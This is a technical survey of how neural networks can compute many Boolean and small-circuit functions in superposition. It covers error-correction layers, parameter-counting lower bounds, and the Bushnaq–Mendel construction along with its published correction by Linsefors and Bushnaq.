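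After discussing the problem with Jake Mendel, one of the researchers behind the construction, Bushnaq reported that biases could help. If a neuron receives about the same positive error on every input, a more negative bias can subtract it. But ANDs that share a feature would still have systematically positive overlaps. False alarms become more likely for every AND that includes feature 1 when that feature is present, and less likely when it is absent. A bias is the same for every input, so it can't adjust to these changes. The two thought this might make it hard to find a general recipe for computations with many steps.

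The objection is more serious for layers that feed directly into each other than for layers that write to a residual stream. In the sum Σ eₖ(ψᵢ · ψₖ), the errors eₖ can all be positive and still cancel if the overlaps between write directions have random signs. With random write directions, this cancellation happens for almost any given input. The random signs that Hänni and colleagues later gave their input weights have the same effect inside a neuron. Neither helps if the write directions are related to the errors, for instance if features that often cause false alarms together also have similar directions. Training might well produce such a pattern, since nothing forces the directions to be random.

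Random signs also can't guarantee that the errors cancel on every input. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which researchers looked for inputs where the errors don't cancel. In the toy networks of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, which only store features, many small changes to the input can all push one readout in the same direction. As superposition formed, these networks became more than three times as vulnerable to changes limited to a tenth of the input's usual size. Shi and colleagues also describe a toy experiment by Stevinson and colleagues (2026) in which a network had enough dimensions to keep its directions perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

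## Error correction, and the limit on how many outputs a network can compute

A network that computes in many steps has to remove noise between them, because the errors can otherwise grow exponentially. Applying a threshold to every output would take too many neurons, since there may be millions of outputs. Hänni and colleagues, and Adler and Shavit in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, instead use write directions whose entries are all whole numbers before scaling. Every coordinate of a noise-free vector is then a whole number too, so the network can round the M coordinates instead of the outputs.

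### The correction layer

The correction layer of Hänni and colleagues takes a vector that represents m yes/no features with small errors and outputs a vector that represents the same features with smaller errors. Their networks have no separate residual stream, so each layer's output replaces the previous vector.

The layer connects each feature to about √(M/s) of the M neurons, chosen at random, and gives each connection a random weight of +1 or −1. These weights also serve as the feature's new write direction.

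1. Each neuron reads the features connected to it, multiplies each reading by its weight and adds up the results. Without noise, the sum would be a whole number. It would be 0 for most neurons, because most features are absent.
2. Each neuron rounds its sum to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. The rounded numbers form the new vector.
3. To read a feature from the new vector, multiply the numbers on its neurons by the feature's weights and take the average.

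The rounding function is a staircase built from ReLUs. One step of the staircase is

3 · ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 · ReLU(x − 2/3)

This equals 0 for any x below 1/3 and 1 for any x above 2/3. The full staircase has four steps and therefore uses eight ReLUs. It turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.9 into 1, but leaves 0.5 unchanged. The noise disappears completely if it is below 1/3 in every neuron.

If the rounding succeeds, absent features add nothing to the new vector, and only storage interference remains. In a network with 4,000 neurons, ten active features and 20 neurons per feature, the active features together use about 200 neurons. An absent feature therefore shares about one neuron with them and reads as about 0.05 or −0.05. In general, with s active features and M neurons, this error is about √(s/M), regardless of how large the incoming errors were.

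The staircase stops at 2, so it can lose information when three or more active features share a neuron. Hänni and colleagues assume that s is below the cube root of M, which makes such collisions rare enough to ignore.

### From one layer to deep circuits

Each neuron in the correction layer reads about m/√(Ms) features. If every reading is off by ε, the random weights make the errors partly cancel, and the total noise is about

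ε × √(m/√(Ms))

This total has to stay below 1/3. For a fixed s, the previous layer leaves errors of about 1/√M, so the noise is about √m/M^(3/4). The noise is small only if m is well below M^1.5.

Hänni and colleagues emulate a circuit of many steps by alternating two kinds of layer. One computes the ANDs that the next step needs, and the other corrects errors in the result. According to their theorem, if at most s features are ever active at once, for a fixed s, a network of width M can emulate a Boolean circuit with m features at each step, where m is about M^1.5 up to logarithmic factors. A circuit with L steps takes 2L layers, and L can be as large as any fixed power of m. The network may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. If s can vary, the circuit needs a network of width about m^(2/3) · s².

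At realistic sizes, the capacity is much lower than M^1.5. Suppose the incoming errors are no larger than √(s/M), and the typical noise in a neuron can be at most 0.1, so that fewer than one neuron in a thousand rounds wrongly. With ten active features, 4,000 neurons could then clean about 800 features, compared with 253,000 under the M^1.5 formula, and a million neurons could clean about three million, compared with one billion. Each of these neurons also needs eight ReLUs. This rough estimate suggests that a layer with a few thousand neurons would gain nothing from this construction.

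The theorem for deep circuits also has less support than the results for single layers. Hänni and colleagues give only a short proof sketch, and Shi and colleagues describe the supporting material as a draft. Hänni and colleagues estimate that a network can store and compute with about M² features, but Shi and colleagues point out that this larger figure is not a theorem.

### What rounding requires

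Rounding works because the possible correct values are known in advance. A yes/no feature can only be 0 or 1, so a reading of 0.9 must be a 1 with some noise. If a feature instead measured how formal a text is on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.9 could be its true value, and rounding it to 1 would lose information. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may well use continuous features, which their theory does not cover.

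A gentler form of noise suppression sets small values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Hänni and colleagues suggest such a function for sparse autoencoders. It would remove the errors on absent features, which cause most of the write-back noise, but not the errors on features that are present.

Error correction is harder still in a transformer because a layer can't replace the residual stream. The layer would have to add the difference between the clean vector and the noisy one without damaging anything else in the stream. Rounding D coordinates with eight ReLUs each would also take 8D neurons, twice as many as an MLP layer typically has.

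### Counting the possible lists

Better error correction could raise the number of outputs only up to a limit. Adler and Shavit derive such a limit by counting how many different tasks a network's weights can specify, so it does not depend on noise.

Suppose that one network design must be able to compute any list of m′ ANDs and deliver them in the order of the list. The design stays the same, and the weights determine which list it computes. Different lists need different weights, because the network has to behave differently. Even if we fix the pairs on the list, we can still put them in m′! different orders. With b bits of parameters there are only 2^b possible settings, so

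b ≥ log₂(m′!) ≈ m′ log₂ m′ − 1.44m′

For a million ANDs, this is 18.5 million bits. A few orders might have shorter descriptions, but almost all need about this many bits.

A network with a fixed number of M × M weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight has a total number of bits proportional to M². It therefore needs a width of at least about √(m′ log m′) to compute any list of m′ ANDs, which means that M neurons can compute at most about M²/log M outputs. The limit for storage alone is exponential in M.

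The same count applies to an MLP layer with 4,000 neurons and a 1,000-dimensional stream. Its two matrices have eight million weights. At 16 bits each, they hold 128 million bits, enough to specify a list of about six million ANDs. At four million outputs, the write-back noise in a layer of this size was as large as the signal, so the two limits are close.

The argument holds for any activation function and any network depth, whether or not the features are in superposition. It also holds if the network is wrong on up to 10% of a set of test inputs, each of which makes exactly one AND on the list true. Two orders that differ on only a few of these inputs could then share the same weights, so Adler and Shavit count only orders that differ from one another on more than 20% of them. A network that is wrong on 10% still matches its own order more closely than any other, so each order needs different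 weights. There are at least (0.8m′)! such orders, and a million ANDs still need 14.5 million bits.

The choice of test inputs matters because, if the list of ANDs is short, most inputs with two active features make none of them true. A network that always outputs zeros would then be right nearly every time, without any information about the list.

### The cost of putting outputs in the right place

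Adler and Shavit's Neural Permutation problem involves no logic. The network receives m features and has to output them in a different order. A design that can produce every order still needs about m log m bits, just as it does for ANDs. Therefore, much of the bits needed go toward delivering each value to the right place.

A network can do the reordering with one matrix, which reads every feature and writes it along the direction of its new position. This creates noise in every coordinate. Adler and Shavit find that the noise becomes small once M is about √m · log m, close to the minimum width from the counting argument. They identify this noise as the obstacle to using fewer neurons.

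The order of the outputs matters less when the list contains only a small share of all possible pairs. A network that may deliver the ANDs in any order must still distinguish between different sets of pairs, which takes at least 18.9 million bits for a million ANDs chosen from the pairs of a million features. This requirement falls as the list approaches the full set of pairs, since there is only one full set. If the network may also make some errors, the proven minimum grows only in proportion to m′ instead of m′ log m′.

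The limit applies to a design that can be set to any list, so a network specialised for one list can be smaller. This makes the limit hard to apply to a trained language model, which computes only one function. Adler and Shavit suggest a possible way around this. If training the same design on differently shuffled versions of a text of r words always produced substantially different functions, the design would need about r log r bits of parameters. They don't prove that the functions would differ this much. They also interpret their result as a limit on how far developers can compress a model, but Shi and colleagues note that this requires showing that the model's task meets the theorem's assumptions.

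### A construction close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also design a network that computes any list of m′ ANDs with about √m′ · log m′ neurons, if at most two input features are active. (Their abstract puts the logarithm under the root, but the theorems do not.) This number of neurons is within a factor of √log m′ of the minimum. Both the inputs and outputs are in superposition.

In the simplest case, each input feature belongs to only one AND.

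1. **Read the inputs.** Each feature's direction is a random pattern of zeros and ones, with about log m ones among the M coordinates. The average over those coordinates is 1 if the feature is active and close to 0 if it is absent.
2. **Compute the ANDs.** Each AND has its own random set of about log m′ neurons, called its output channel. Connect both of its inputs to all these neurons with weight 1 and give every neuron a bias of −1. The neurons then output 1 if both inputs are active, and 0 otherwise.
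3. **Write the results.** The average over each channel gives the value of its AND. The network writes this value along a new random pattern of zeros and ones.
4. **Round.** ReLUs turn every coordinate below 1/4 into exactly 0 and every coordinate above 3/4 into exactly 1.

The network never stores a list of all the inputs or all the outputs. The matrix that reads the features and the matrix that connects them to the channels are both large, but the network uses only their product, which has just M × M entries. The same is true of the matrices that average the channels and write the results. Their product is the sum of write directions times readout vectors that produced the write-back noise in the single-layer derivation.

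That noise is still present, but here we can estimate it without assuming that any errors cancel. With two active inputs, about log m′ neurons are active after step 2. Each of them belongs to about m′ log m′/M channels and adds about 1/log m′ to the average of each. The false values across all outputs therefore add up to about m′ log m′/M. Each output writes to any given coordinate with a probability of about log m′/M, so the noise per coordinate is about

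m′ log² m′/M²

With logarithms to base 2, bringing this average down to 1/4 for a million ANDs takes about 40,000 neurons, compared with a million at one neuron per AND. Keeping every coordinate below 1/4 takes somewhat more than 40,000.

Rounding then removes the noise completely, so the next set of ANDs starts from exact values. Any number of these networks can be chained without errors building up. A random choice of patterns occasionally fails, but the designer can test the network on every pair of active inputs and draw new patterns if it gets any pair wrong. The finished network is then correct on every allowed input.

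For large enough lists, this construction needs fewer neurons than the m^(2/3) of Hänni and colleagues, partly because it gives each output only about log m′ neurons instead of √(M/s). Their correction layer has to work even if every reading contains an error. In this construction the incoming vector is exact, so most readings of absent features are exactly zero, and a neuron receives only a few small errors.

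### Features that belong to many ANDs

Output channels work badly for a feature that belongs to many ANDs, because the feature has to connect to all their channels. Adler and Shavit define a feature's influence as the number of outputs it can affect. If two active features each have influence t, each connects to about t · log m′ neurons, where m′ is the number of ANDs. By chance they share about t² · log m′/√m′ neurons, which become active even if the AND of these two features isn't one the network has to compute. This number stays below log m′ only if t is at most the fourth root of m′, which is about 32 for a million ANDs.

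Features with more influence than this need a different method, but there can't be many of them. A million ANDs have two million inputs, so at most about 63,000 features can belong to more than 32 ANDs. Adler and Shavit connect each of these features to a random 1/32 of the neurons, regardless of which ANDs it belongs to. Any two of them then share about log m′ neurons, which is enough for the network to read their AND, as in the Universal AND.

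If an AND combines a high-influence feature with a low-influence one, the low-influence feature connects only to neurons that its partner also uses. Even this method fails for features that belong to more than √m′ ANDs (1,000 in the example), so each of those features gets its own coordinates in the input vector. If two of them are active at once, the noise would produce many false outputs, so a special neuron switches off this part of the network and another part computes their AND.

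Most of these methods also work for more than two active inputs, but the special neuron does not. Adler and Shavit therefore use many copies of the network and divide the features among them at random. With enough copies, every pair of active features appears in at least one copy without the other active features. This increases the width by a factor of about s · 2^s · log m. For s = 10 active features out of m = 1,000,000, the factor is about 200,000, which would make the network far larger than one with a separate neuron for each AND. They list this exponential growth in s as a limitation.

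Some limit on the number of active features is probably unavoidable. Ryan Williams pointed out to Adler and Shavit that without one, computing the ANDs in a single layer with even modest superposition would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. This conjecture in complexity theory is about how quickly a computer can find two perpendicular vectors in a long list.

Later work found similar output channels in small trained networks.

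### Why the Universal AND needs fewer neurons

For large m, the width of the Universal AND is far below the minimum of √(m′ log m′). The two results are compatible because the Universal AND is a single fixed task, so its weights don't have to encode a list, and it doesn't write each result along a chosen direction. Output weights that wrote each result on a chosen list along a chosen direction would have to encode that list, so the counting argument would apply to them.

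The permitted error does not explain the difference. Shi and colleagues point out that thresholding at 1/2 makes a readout exact if its error is always less than 1/2.

| Task | Outputs written compactly for later layers? | Width, up to constant factors | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of every pair of m features, separate inputs (Hänni and colleagues) | No | log⁸(m)/ε² | Below ε |
| AND of every pair, inputs in superposition (Hänni and colleagues) | No | √m/ε², times logarithms | Below ε |
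| Circuit with m features at each of many steps (Hänni and colleagues, proof sketch) | Yes | m^(2/3) · s², times logarithms | Small after each correction, fails on a negligible fraction of inputs |
| Any ordered list of m′ ANDs, construction (Adler and Shavit) | Yes | √m′ · log m′ | None, with at most two active inputs |
| Any ordered list of m′ ANDs, lower bound (Adler and Shavit) | Applies either way | √(m′ log m′) | Applies even if the network fails on a fixed share of test inputs below one half |

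The lower bound in the last row assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. For a million ANDs, it is about 4,500 neurons, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors.

### Switching off the noise

A network can also avoid noise without rounding its values. *Ping pong computation in superposition*, a forum post also titled *block structured computation in superposition*, describes a network that contains many small circuits and runs exactly one at a time. Each circuit is a neural network d neurons wide, and its values can be continuous.

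The construction divides D neurons into D/d blocks of d neurons each and assigns each ordered pair of blocks (i, j) to a different circuit. The network's input consists of the circuit's input and two labels that identify its blocks. The network first loads the circuit's input into block i. The weights from block i to block j then compute the circuit's first layer.

Block i also sends values to all the other blocks, which would normally cause interference. But the label for block j adds a very large negative bias to every block except j, so the ReLU sets those blocks to exactly zero. The next layer of the circuit runs from j back to i, and the layers keep alternating direction until the circuit is finished. The label of the sending block supplies the circuit's biases.

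There are (D/d)² ordered pairs, so the network holds D²/d² circuits. It needs two extra layers for loading and unloading, and some extra neurons for the labels. For wide networks and circuits eight neurons wide and ten layers deep, a rough limit from counting parameters is only about 1.35 times the number of circuits this network holds.

The author describes the construction as having zero error. The author tested a single layer of an earlier version with 16,384 random circuits, each eight neurons wide, in a network with 1,024 neurons plus 256 for the labels. The author considers a one-layer test enough to validate the method because the output has the same format as the input.

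The author insists on zero error because neural networks can greatly amplify small errors. The author is sceptical of any construction with noise in its intermediate layers, because the constants in its formulas may be very large. A network that usually works perfectly and occasionally fails completely is easier to analyse with concrete numbers.

The method works only when exactly one circuit is active and the input already identifies it. The construction doesn't directly extend to several active circuits, because each circuit's labels would switch off blocks that the others need. A real network would also have to determine which circuit to run.

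A commenter on the post pointed out another problem with the task. If the first layer is allowed to encode the circuit's identity in any way, it could send a complete description of the circuit's weights to a general-purpose emulator in the later layers. Those layers would then need hardly any space for the circuits themselves, although the network would still have to store the descriptions somewhere. Another commenter agreed that this was a good argument against the setup. Requiring the circuits to be very deep compared with the network's width would partly prevent this workaround.

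### Plateaus in GPT-2

If a trained network corrects errors, small changes to its activations should have little effect on its output, because later layers would remove them. Larger changes should push some values past a threshold and have a much stronger effect.

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for this pattern in GPT-2 small in 2023. Hänni and colleagues report that the two found plateaus around the model's activation vectors, within which small changes barely affected the output, and call this weak evidence for error correction. A plateau shows that the later layers are insensitive to small changes, but they could be insensitive for other reasons. An experiment would support the theory more directly if it showed that those layers restore the values of particular features.

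## The first construction for general circuits and its mistake

In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel asked whether a network could run any computation in superposition, not only very small ones like AND gates. *Circuits in superposition*, which they wrote at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sketches a way to pack many small neural networks, or circuits, into one large network. Their noise estimate for a single layer has held up, but they miscalculated how the noise builds up over several layers.

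### The setup

There are T circuits, each a small residual network with its own stream of c dimensions and d neurons per layer. The large network has the same number of layers as the circuits, a stream of D dimensions and M neurons per layer. Together the circuits have more than D stream dimensions and more than M neurons per layer, so they have to share both. At most z circuits receive a nonzero input on any one run.

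Bushnaq and Mendel require each circuit to tolerate some noise, meaning that a small random disturbance to the inputs of its neurons changes its later activations only slightly. If some circuits tolerate less noise than others, the most sensitive one sets the noise limit for all of them.

Each circuit gets a random c-dimensional subspace of the large stream. A matrix Eₜ with D rows and c columns describes this subspace. Its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, but not to the columns of other circuits. If aₜ is the list of c numbers in circuit t's own stream, the large stream should contain

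x = Σ Eₜaₜ + δ, summing over all T circuits

where δ is an error that has to stay small. This is the formula for stored features, with a short list of numbers in place of each single value. The c numbers of a circuit don't have to be sparse, and they don't have to be yes/no values.

### The weights as sums over circuits

Let Pₜ be the circuit's own input weights, Qₜ its own output weights, and Kₜ a matrix that assigns its neurons to neurons of the large network. The weights of a large layer are then

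W_in = Σ KₜPₜEₜᵀ

W_out = Σ (1/S) EₜQₜKₜᵀ

where S is the embedding redundancy, the number of large neurons that stand for one circuit neuron. Reading each product from right to left gives the order of the steps for one circuit.

1. Eₜᵀ reads the circuit's c numbers from the large stream.
2. Pₜ turns them into inputs for the circuit's d neurons.
3. Kₜ copies each of these inputs onto about log M large neurons. Every large neuron adds up what it receives from all the circuits assigned to it and applies the nonlinearity once.
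4. (1/S) Kₜᵀ averages the copies of each circuit neuron.
5. Qₜ turns the d averages into the circuit's output, a list of c numbers.
6. Eₜ writes this output to the circuit's subspace of the stream.

Each circuit neuron needs several copies because circuits share the large neurons. With only one copy, two active circuits sharing a large neuron would both get a wrong value, so the network could safely run only one circuit at a time. As with the ANDs, averaging over several neurons keeps the error small, but more circuits then share each large neuron.

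To choose the copies for a circuit, Bushnaq and Mendel divide the M neurons at random into sets of d. They connect the circuit to each set with probability d log(M)/M. Within a connected set, each neuron stands for a different neuron of the circuit, matched at random. There are M/d sets, so a circuit is connected to log M of them on average. With 4,000 neurons and natural logarithms, that is about eight copies.

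### Read-in interference

Read-in interference is the noise a circuit picks up from other circuits' outputs when it reads from the residual stream. Suppose an active circuit has written a vector of length a. Another circuit reads from a different random subspace, and the vector's projection onto that subspace has length about a√(c/D). If the second circuit's input weights stretch vectors by a factor of at most w, its neurons receive noise of up to about wa√(c/D).

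That is the noise from one active circuit in the input of one other circuit. But a large neuron carries input weights for about Td log(M)/M circuits, and each of these sets of weights picks up something from each of the z active circuits. If the errors have random signs, the total in one neuron is about

wa · √(zTcd · log(M) / (MD))

The total number of circuits, T, appears here even though only z are active. A commenter on the post asked why, and the answer was that the subspaces overlap, so an inactive circuit's weights pick up part of what the active circuits have written.

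### Read-out interference

Read-out interference is an error in the average over a circuit neuron's copies. It occurs when some of the copies also belong to other active circuits and therefore misfire. Each copy belongs to a given other circuit with probability d log(M)/M. Suppose a circuit can tolerate misfires in a fraction f of the copies. Bushnaq and Mendel estimate that the chance of more misfires than this for one circuit neuron is below roughly

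(e · zd · log(M) / (fM))^(f · log M)

where e is about 2.718. As M grows, the expression in brackets shrinks and the exponent increases, so the chance falls faster than any fixed power of M. This is enough to cover all Td circuit neurons at once, under two conditions. The number of circuit neurons may grow only as a power of M, and the active circuits together must have far fewer neurons than the large layer.

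They conclude that read-out interference vanishes in very wide networks and that read-in interference dominates the total error. The first conclusion is doubtful at realistic widths. With ten active circuits of eight neurons each, in a layer of 4,000 neurons about one copy in six would be shared with an active circuit, compared with about one in 900 in a layer of a million neurons.

### How many circuits fit

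The read-in noise stays below what the circuits tolerate only if zTcd is well below MD, up to the logarithm. Since cd is proportional to the number of weights in a circuit's layer and MD to the number in a large layer, the condition can be stated in terms of parameters. If each circuit has n parameters, the large network needs about

N ≈ z · T · n

parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Without superposition, the number of circuits could be at most M/d. With it, the number is about MD/(zcd), so it grows with the number of weights and not with the number of neurons.

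Bushnaq and Mendel thought that further work might remove the logarithm and improve the constants. They doubted that any construction could use fewer parameters than the circuits have in total, for the same reason as in Adler and Shavit's counting argument.

The formula N ≈ zTn leaves out how much noise a circuit can tolerate. The required number of parameters grows with the square of wa/ε, where ε is the largest tolerable noise. A circuit that tolerates noise only a tenth as large as its signal therefore needs 100 times as many parameters as one that tolerates noise as large as the signal.

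This matters a great deal at ordinary sizes. A layer with 4,000 neurons and a stream of 1,000 dimensions fits only 500 circuits if each has its own eight neurons and two stream dimensions, even though the layer has 250,000 times as many weights as a layer of one circuit. With one active circuit and wa = 1, the noise formula gives 0.1 at about 300 circuits, so at that noise level superposition would hold fewer circuits than separate neurons do. In a network 100 times as wide, the formula allows about 1.9 million circuits, compared with 50,000 without sharing. These figures ignore constant factors, which the sketch doesn't determine.

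The circuits need not perform unrelated tasks. A later circuit can use the outputs of earlier ones as inputs, so in principle the construction covers large computations built from many parts. A commenter asked how two circuits in series differ from a single deeper one. The reply in the thread was that a later circuit can draw on several earlier ones and be active on a different set of inputs from any of them. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dogs both feed a detector for dogs facing either way.

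### Easy to read out, noisy to write back

The sketch treats the readout as the easy part, which is consistent with the single-layer derivation, where writing the readouts back was the bottleneck. Read-out interference is the error in one circuit's own averages, which can be very small. Write-back noise is the sum of such errors over all T circuits. This sum affects a circuit only when the circuit reads the stream in the next layer, where it counts as input noise.

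The matrices above allow a rough estimate of the sum, which the post does not contain. Suppose an active circuit's neurons have activations of total length a. Each of these neurons has S copies, and each copy also serves about TdS/M neurons of other circuits. The averages for those neurons each pick up 1/S of an activation that isn't theirs. With z active circuits, the squares of all these false values add up to about za²Td/M. If the circuits' output weights leave lengths roughly unchanged, W_out writes an error of the same total size to the stream. A circuit that reads c of the D dimensions picks up a share c/D of the squares, so the noise it receives is about

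a · √(zTcd / (MD))

Apart from the logarithm and the factor w, this equals the read-in noise that limits the sketch. Readout errors that are harmless in each circuit therefore add up to a total as large as the overlap between the active circuits' correct outputs.

A layer's read-in noise comes from both the correct outputs and the errors that earlier layers have written. Bushnaq and Mendel estimated only the noise from correct outputs. This makes no difference in the first layer, because the stream contains only the inputs at that point.

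### Where the argument fails

The argument for deep networks proceeds by induction, and Bushnaq and Mendel say themselves that they only "sort-of" prove the result. At the start, the stream is exactly Σ Eₜaₜ, so δ is zero. For each layer, they assume that δ is small beforehand and have to show that it is still small afterwards. The neurons of circuit t receive

PₜEₜᵀx = Pₜaₜ + Σ PₜEₜᵀEₛaₛ + PₜEₜᵀδ

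where the sum runs over all other circuits s. Pₜaₜ is the correct input, and the sum is the read-in interference. PₜEₜᵀδ is the error inherited from earlier layers, and the sketch contains no estimate of how it grows. Even the exchange in the comments about read-in noise sets δ to zero for simplicity.

Linda Linsefors found the problem when she did the calculation herself. In a comment on *Circuits in superposition*, she gave her result without the calculation and added that Bushnaq had suggested a different embedding that seemed to work. She and Bushnaq published a correction in June 2025, in which they say the error propagation calculations for networks with several layers were incorrect.

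Bushnaq later traced the fault to the output weights, W_out. He now thinks that writing each circuit's result back separately is extremely noisy. He says the mistake in W_out was his own and credits Linsefors with correcting him.

A simple estimate, again not taken from the post, illustrates how quickly such errors can grow. Suppose every circuit's output is off by a vector of length ε, including the outputs of inactive circuits. If the errors are unrelated, W_out adds up T of them to a vector of length ε√T. A circuit reading c dimensions of the stream then receives an error of about

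ε × √(Tc/D)

The factor √(Tc/D) is greater than 1 whenever the circuits together have more stream dimensions than the large network, which is the purpose of using superposition. With 3,000 circuits of two dimensions each and a 1,000-dimensional stream, it is about 2.4. If the circuits pass errors on without shrinking them, five layers multiply an error by about 88, so an error of 0.01 becomes almost as large as the signal. In their correction, Linsefors and Bushnaq give a growth factor of the same form for networks with neither a residual stream nor noise suppression.

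Requiring circuits to tolerate noise doesn't prevent this growth by itself, because each circuit's activations can still change slightly, and thousands of slight changes can add up to a large one. The corrected construction has a stricter requirement for inactive circuits and uses a different embedding.

### What survived the correction

Since August 2025, the post has carried a note that some of its mathematics is wrong, but that the errors do not change the main conclusions very much. The most important conclusion is that the number of circuits grows with the number of parameters in the large network. Linsefors and Bushnaq reach the same conclusion with their corrected embedding. The counting argument for an upper limit does not depend on the faulty calculation.

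The one-layer noise estimate also still holds, as does the idea of spreading each circuit neuron over several large neurons. But the sketch no longer supports the claim that these particular weights can run circuits of any depth. Bushnaq and Mendel expected their construction to extend without major changes to full transformers and to convolutional networks, which are mostly used for images. They were still working on the error bounds for attention layers when they published.

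### Tentative implications for real networks

Bushnaq and Mendel draw four implications for trained networks, all with strong reservations. They chose the construction because it is easy to analyse, and other designs may work better at finite width. Bushnaq and Mendel also ignore correlations between circuits, and they don't know whether real data is sparse in a way that would favour such circuits. The construction shows that weights can implement these circuits, but not that training would find such weights.

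- **There is no superposition in parameter space.** A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, but it can't implement more distinct operations than it has parameters. This is the best supported of the four, because it also follows from counting bits. It is only an upper limit, however. In *rotations in superposition*, a later test of the corrected construction, Bushnaq doubts that any current model comes close to one circuit per weight.
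- **Circuits need not follow the layers.** The sketch lines up each layer of a circuit with a layer of the large network, but only for convenience. In a deeper network, the copies of one circuit neuron could be spread over several layers. A researcher who examined the stream at one layer would then find many half-finished results that are hard to interpret. Bushnaq and Mendel call this cross-layer superposition.
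- **Features need not be single directions.** Each circuit has its own subspace, and within it the circuit can represent its values in any way that tolerates noise. Methods that look only for single directions could miss how such a circuit works.
- **The weights might split into one part per circuit.** In the sketch, all the parameters of the large network are a sum of contributions from the individual circuits. If this is also true of trained networks, an optimisation procedure might be able to recover the circuits from the weights. Apollo Research was already working on one, and Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues published a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition in 2025. For the output weights, Bushnaq no longer expects networks to use such a sum in most cases.

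## The corrected construction and its error bounds

The construction Linsefors and Bushnaq published to correct the sketch still gives each circuit neuron several copies in the large network. The main change is that the ReLU now removes most of the noise at every layer. This requires small errors to have no effect on inactive circuits. Each circuit's values also go straight to its neurons in the next layer instead of passing through a stream that all circuits share.

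The error bounds for this construction are estimates of typical sizes, mostly without constant factors. They are not theorems.

### The network and its assumptions

The large network is a plain MLP with D neurons in every layer. It has no residual stream, so each layer's activations A replace the previous ones:

Aˡ = ReLU(Wˡ Aˡ⁻¹)

Here l is the layer number. D is therefore both the number of neurons per layer and the width of the next layer's input. Each of the T circuits is a small MLP of the same kind, with d neurons per layer, as many layers as the large network, and its own weights wₜ. The aim is to fit many more than the D/d circuits that would fit if each had its own neurons.

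Linsefors and Bushnaq make four assumptions.

1. **Few circuits are active.** On any one input, at most z circuits are active, and z is far smaller than D/d.
2. **Inactive circuits are robust to noise.** A small error in the activations of an inactive circuit has no effect at all on its activations in the next layer.
3. **Inactive means zero.** All neurons of an inactive circuit have activation 0.
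4. **Weights are uncorrelated.** The weights of different circuits in the same layer have nothing to do with one another, so errors that pass through them have random signs.

The second assumption is stricter than the sketch's requirement that noise change a circuit's activations only slightly, and it doesn't hold for ReLU circuits without biases. In these circuits, halving the input halves the output, so an input that has an effect at full size still has some effect at a hundredth of the size. A negative bias solves this because the neuron then outputs zero for any input below a threshold. Linsefors and Bushnaq leave biases out of their formulas, but they say that adding two neurons to any circuit can make it robust enough. This greatly reduces the number of small circuits that fit. Going from two neurons to four, for example, doubles d, and the number that fit falls with the square of d.

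The fourth assumption excludes circuits that do similar things. Similar circuits could share some of their machinery, which would save space, but their errors could also add up systematically. When Linsefors and Bushnaq later tested the construction, this assumption was false for their test circuits, and they had to change the embedding.

*rotations in superposition*, which describes that test, adds a fifth assumption, that active circuits must not amplify errors relative to their signal, and says this was always necessary. If a circuit doubled its errors at every layer, an error from layer 1 would be 32 times as large at layer 6, even with no other circuits in the network. The requirement only has to hold on average across layers, so a circuit can amplify errors at a single layer if, for instance, it corrects them every few layers.

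### How the circuits share neurons

Linsefors and Bushnaq divide the D neurons of a layer into d groups of D/d neurons. The first neuron of every circuit has its copies in the first group, the second neuron in the second group, and so on. Two neurons of the same circuit therefore never share a large neuron, which is important because they are often active together.

Each circuit neuron gets S evenly spaced copies within its group, where S is the embedding redundancy, and a circuit uses the same positions in all d groups. The spacings must be chosen so that no two circuits share more than one position. With S = 3, spacings of 1 and 2 conflict because a circuit at positions (0, 1, 2) and one at (0, 2, 4) share both 0 and 2. Spacings of 1, 3 and 5 work because (0, 1, 2), (0, 3, 6) and (0, 5, 10) share only 0. In general, the allowed spacings are numbers whose prime factors are all larger than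 S, multiplied by powers of S.

A larger S makes the circuits more robust, but it also makes the one-position rule harder to satisfy. Each circuit uses S(S − 1)/2 pairs of positions, and no other circuit can use any of the same pairs. Since a group has only D/d positions, it follows that

T · S(S − 1) ≤ (D/d)(D/d − 1)

In a layer with 10,000 neurons and 25,000 circuits of four neurons each, this limit caps S at 16. By a rough count, the scheme with prime factors reaches about 7. Linsefors and Bushnaq know that their scheme falls short of the limit and invite readers to find a better one.

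### The weights

Let Kₜ be the matrix that assigns circuit t's neurons to their copies. It has D rows and d columns, with a 1 for each copy and 0 everywhere else. The matrix Uₜ = (1/S) Kₜᵀ does the reverse and averages the copies of each neuron. The weights of the large network are

Wˡ = Σ Kₜˡ wₜˡ Uₜˡ⁻¹, summing over all T circuits

For each circuit, this product carries out three steps, from right to left.

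1. Uₜˡ⁻¹ averages the copies of the circuit's neurons in the previous layer.
2. wₜˡ applies the circuit's own weights.
3. Kₜˡ copies each result to S neurons in the new layer.

Each large neuron sums its inputs from all the circuits that use it (about 70 in the example with S = 7) and then applies the ReLU once. All entries of Kₜ are positive or zero, so the copies have the same sign as the original. If a circuit ran alone with exact input, its average would also be exact.

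Linsefors and Bushnaq randomly shuffle the circuits' positions before each layer, so that circuits that share a neuron in one layer usually don't in the next. They noticed that this was necessary only while programming the construction.

The designer can choose how the circuits' inputs enter the first layer, so the input vector can already contain the results of each circuit's first multiplication, on the right neurons. W¹ is then the identity matrix. Linsefors and Bushnaq admit that this may be a kind of cheating, but point out that a trained network could do the same. Later layers don't have this advantage, because their input is whatever the previous layer computed.

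### Three sources of error

The network's estimate of circuit t's activations is the average Uₜ A. The error εₜ is the difference between this estimate and the correct activations aₜ. To find out where it comes from, we can treat the ReLU as a switch: a neuron with a positive input is open and passes its input on, and any other neuron is closed and outputs 0. Let G be the matrix that keeps the open neurons and sets the rest to zero, and let Gₜ be the same matrix for the case in which circuit t runs alone without noise. The error then has three parts:

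- **Embedding overlap:** Uₜ G Σ Kᵤ wᵤ aᵤ, summing over all other circuits u. Correct signals of active circuits reach other circuits through shared neurons.
- **Propagation:** Uₜ G Σ Kᵤ wᵤ εᵤ, summing over all circuits. Errors from the previous layer pass into this one.
- **ReLU switching:** Uₜ (G − Gₜ) Kₜ wₜ aₜ. Noise opens a neuron that should be closed, or closes one that should be open.

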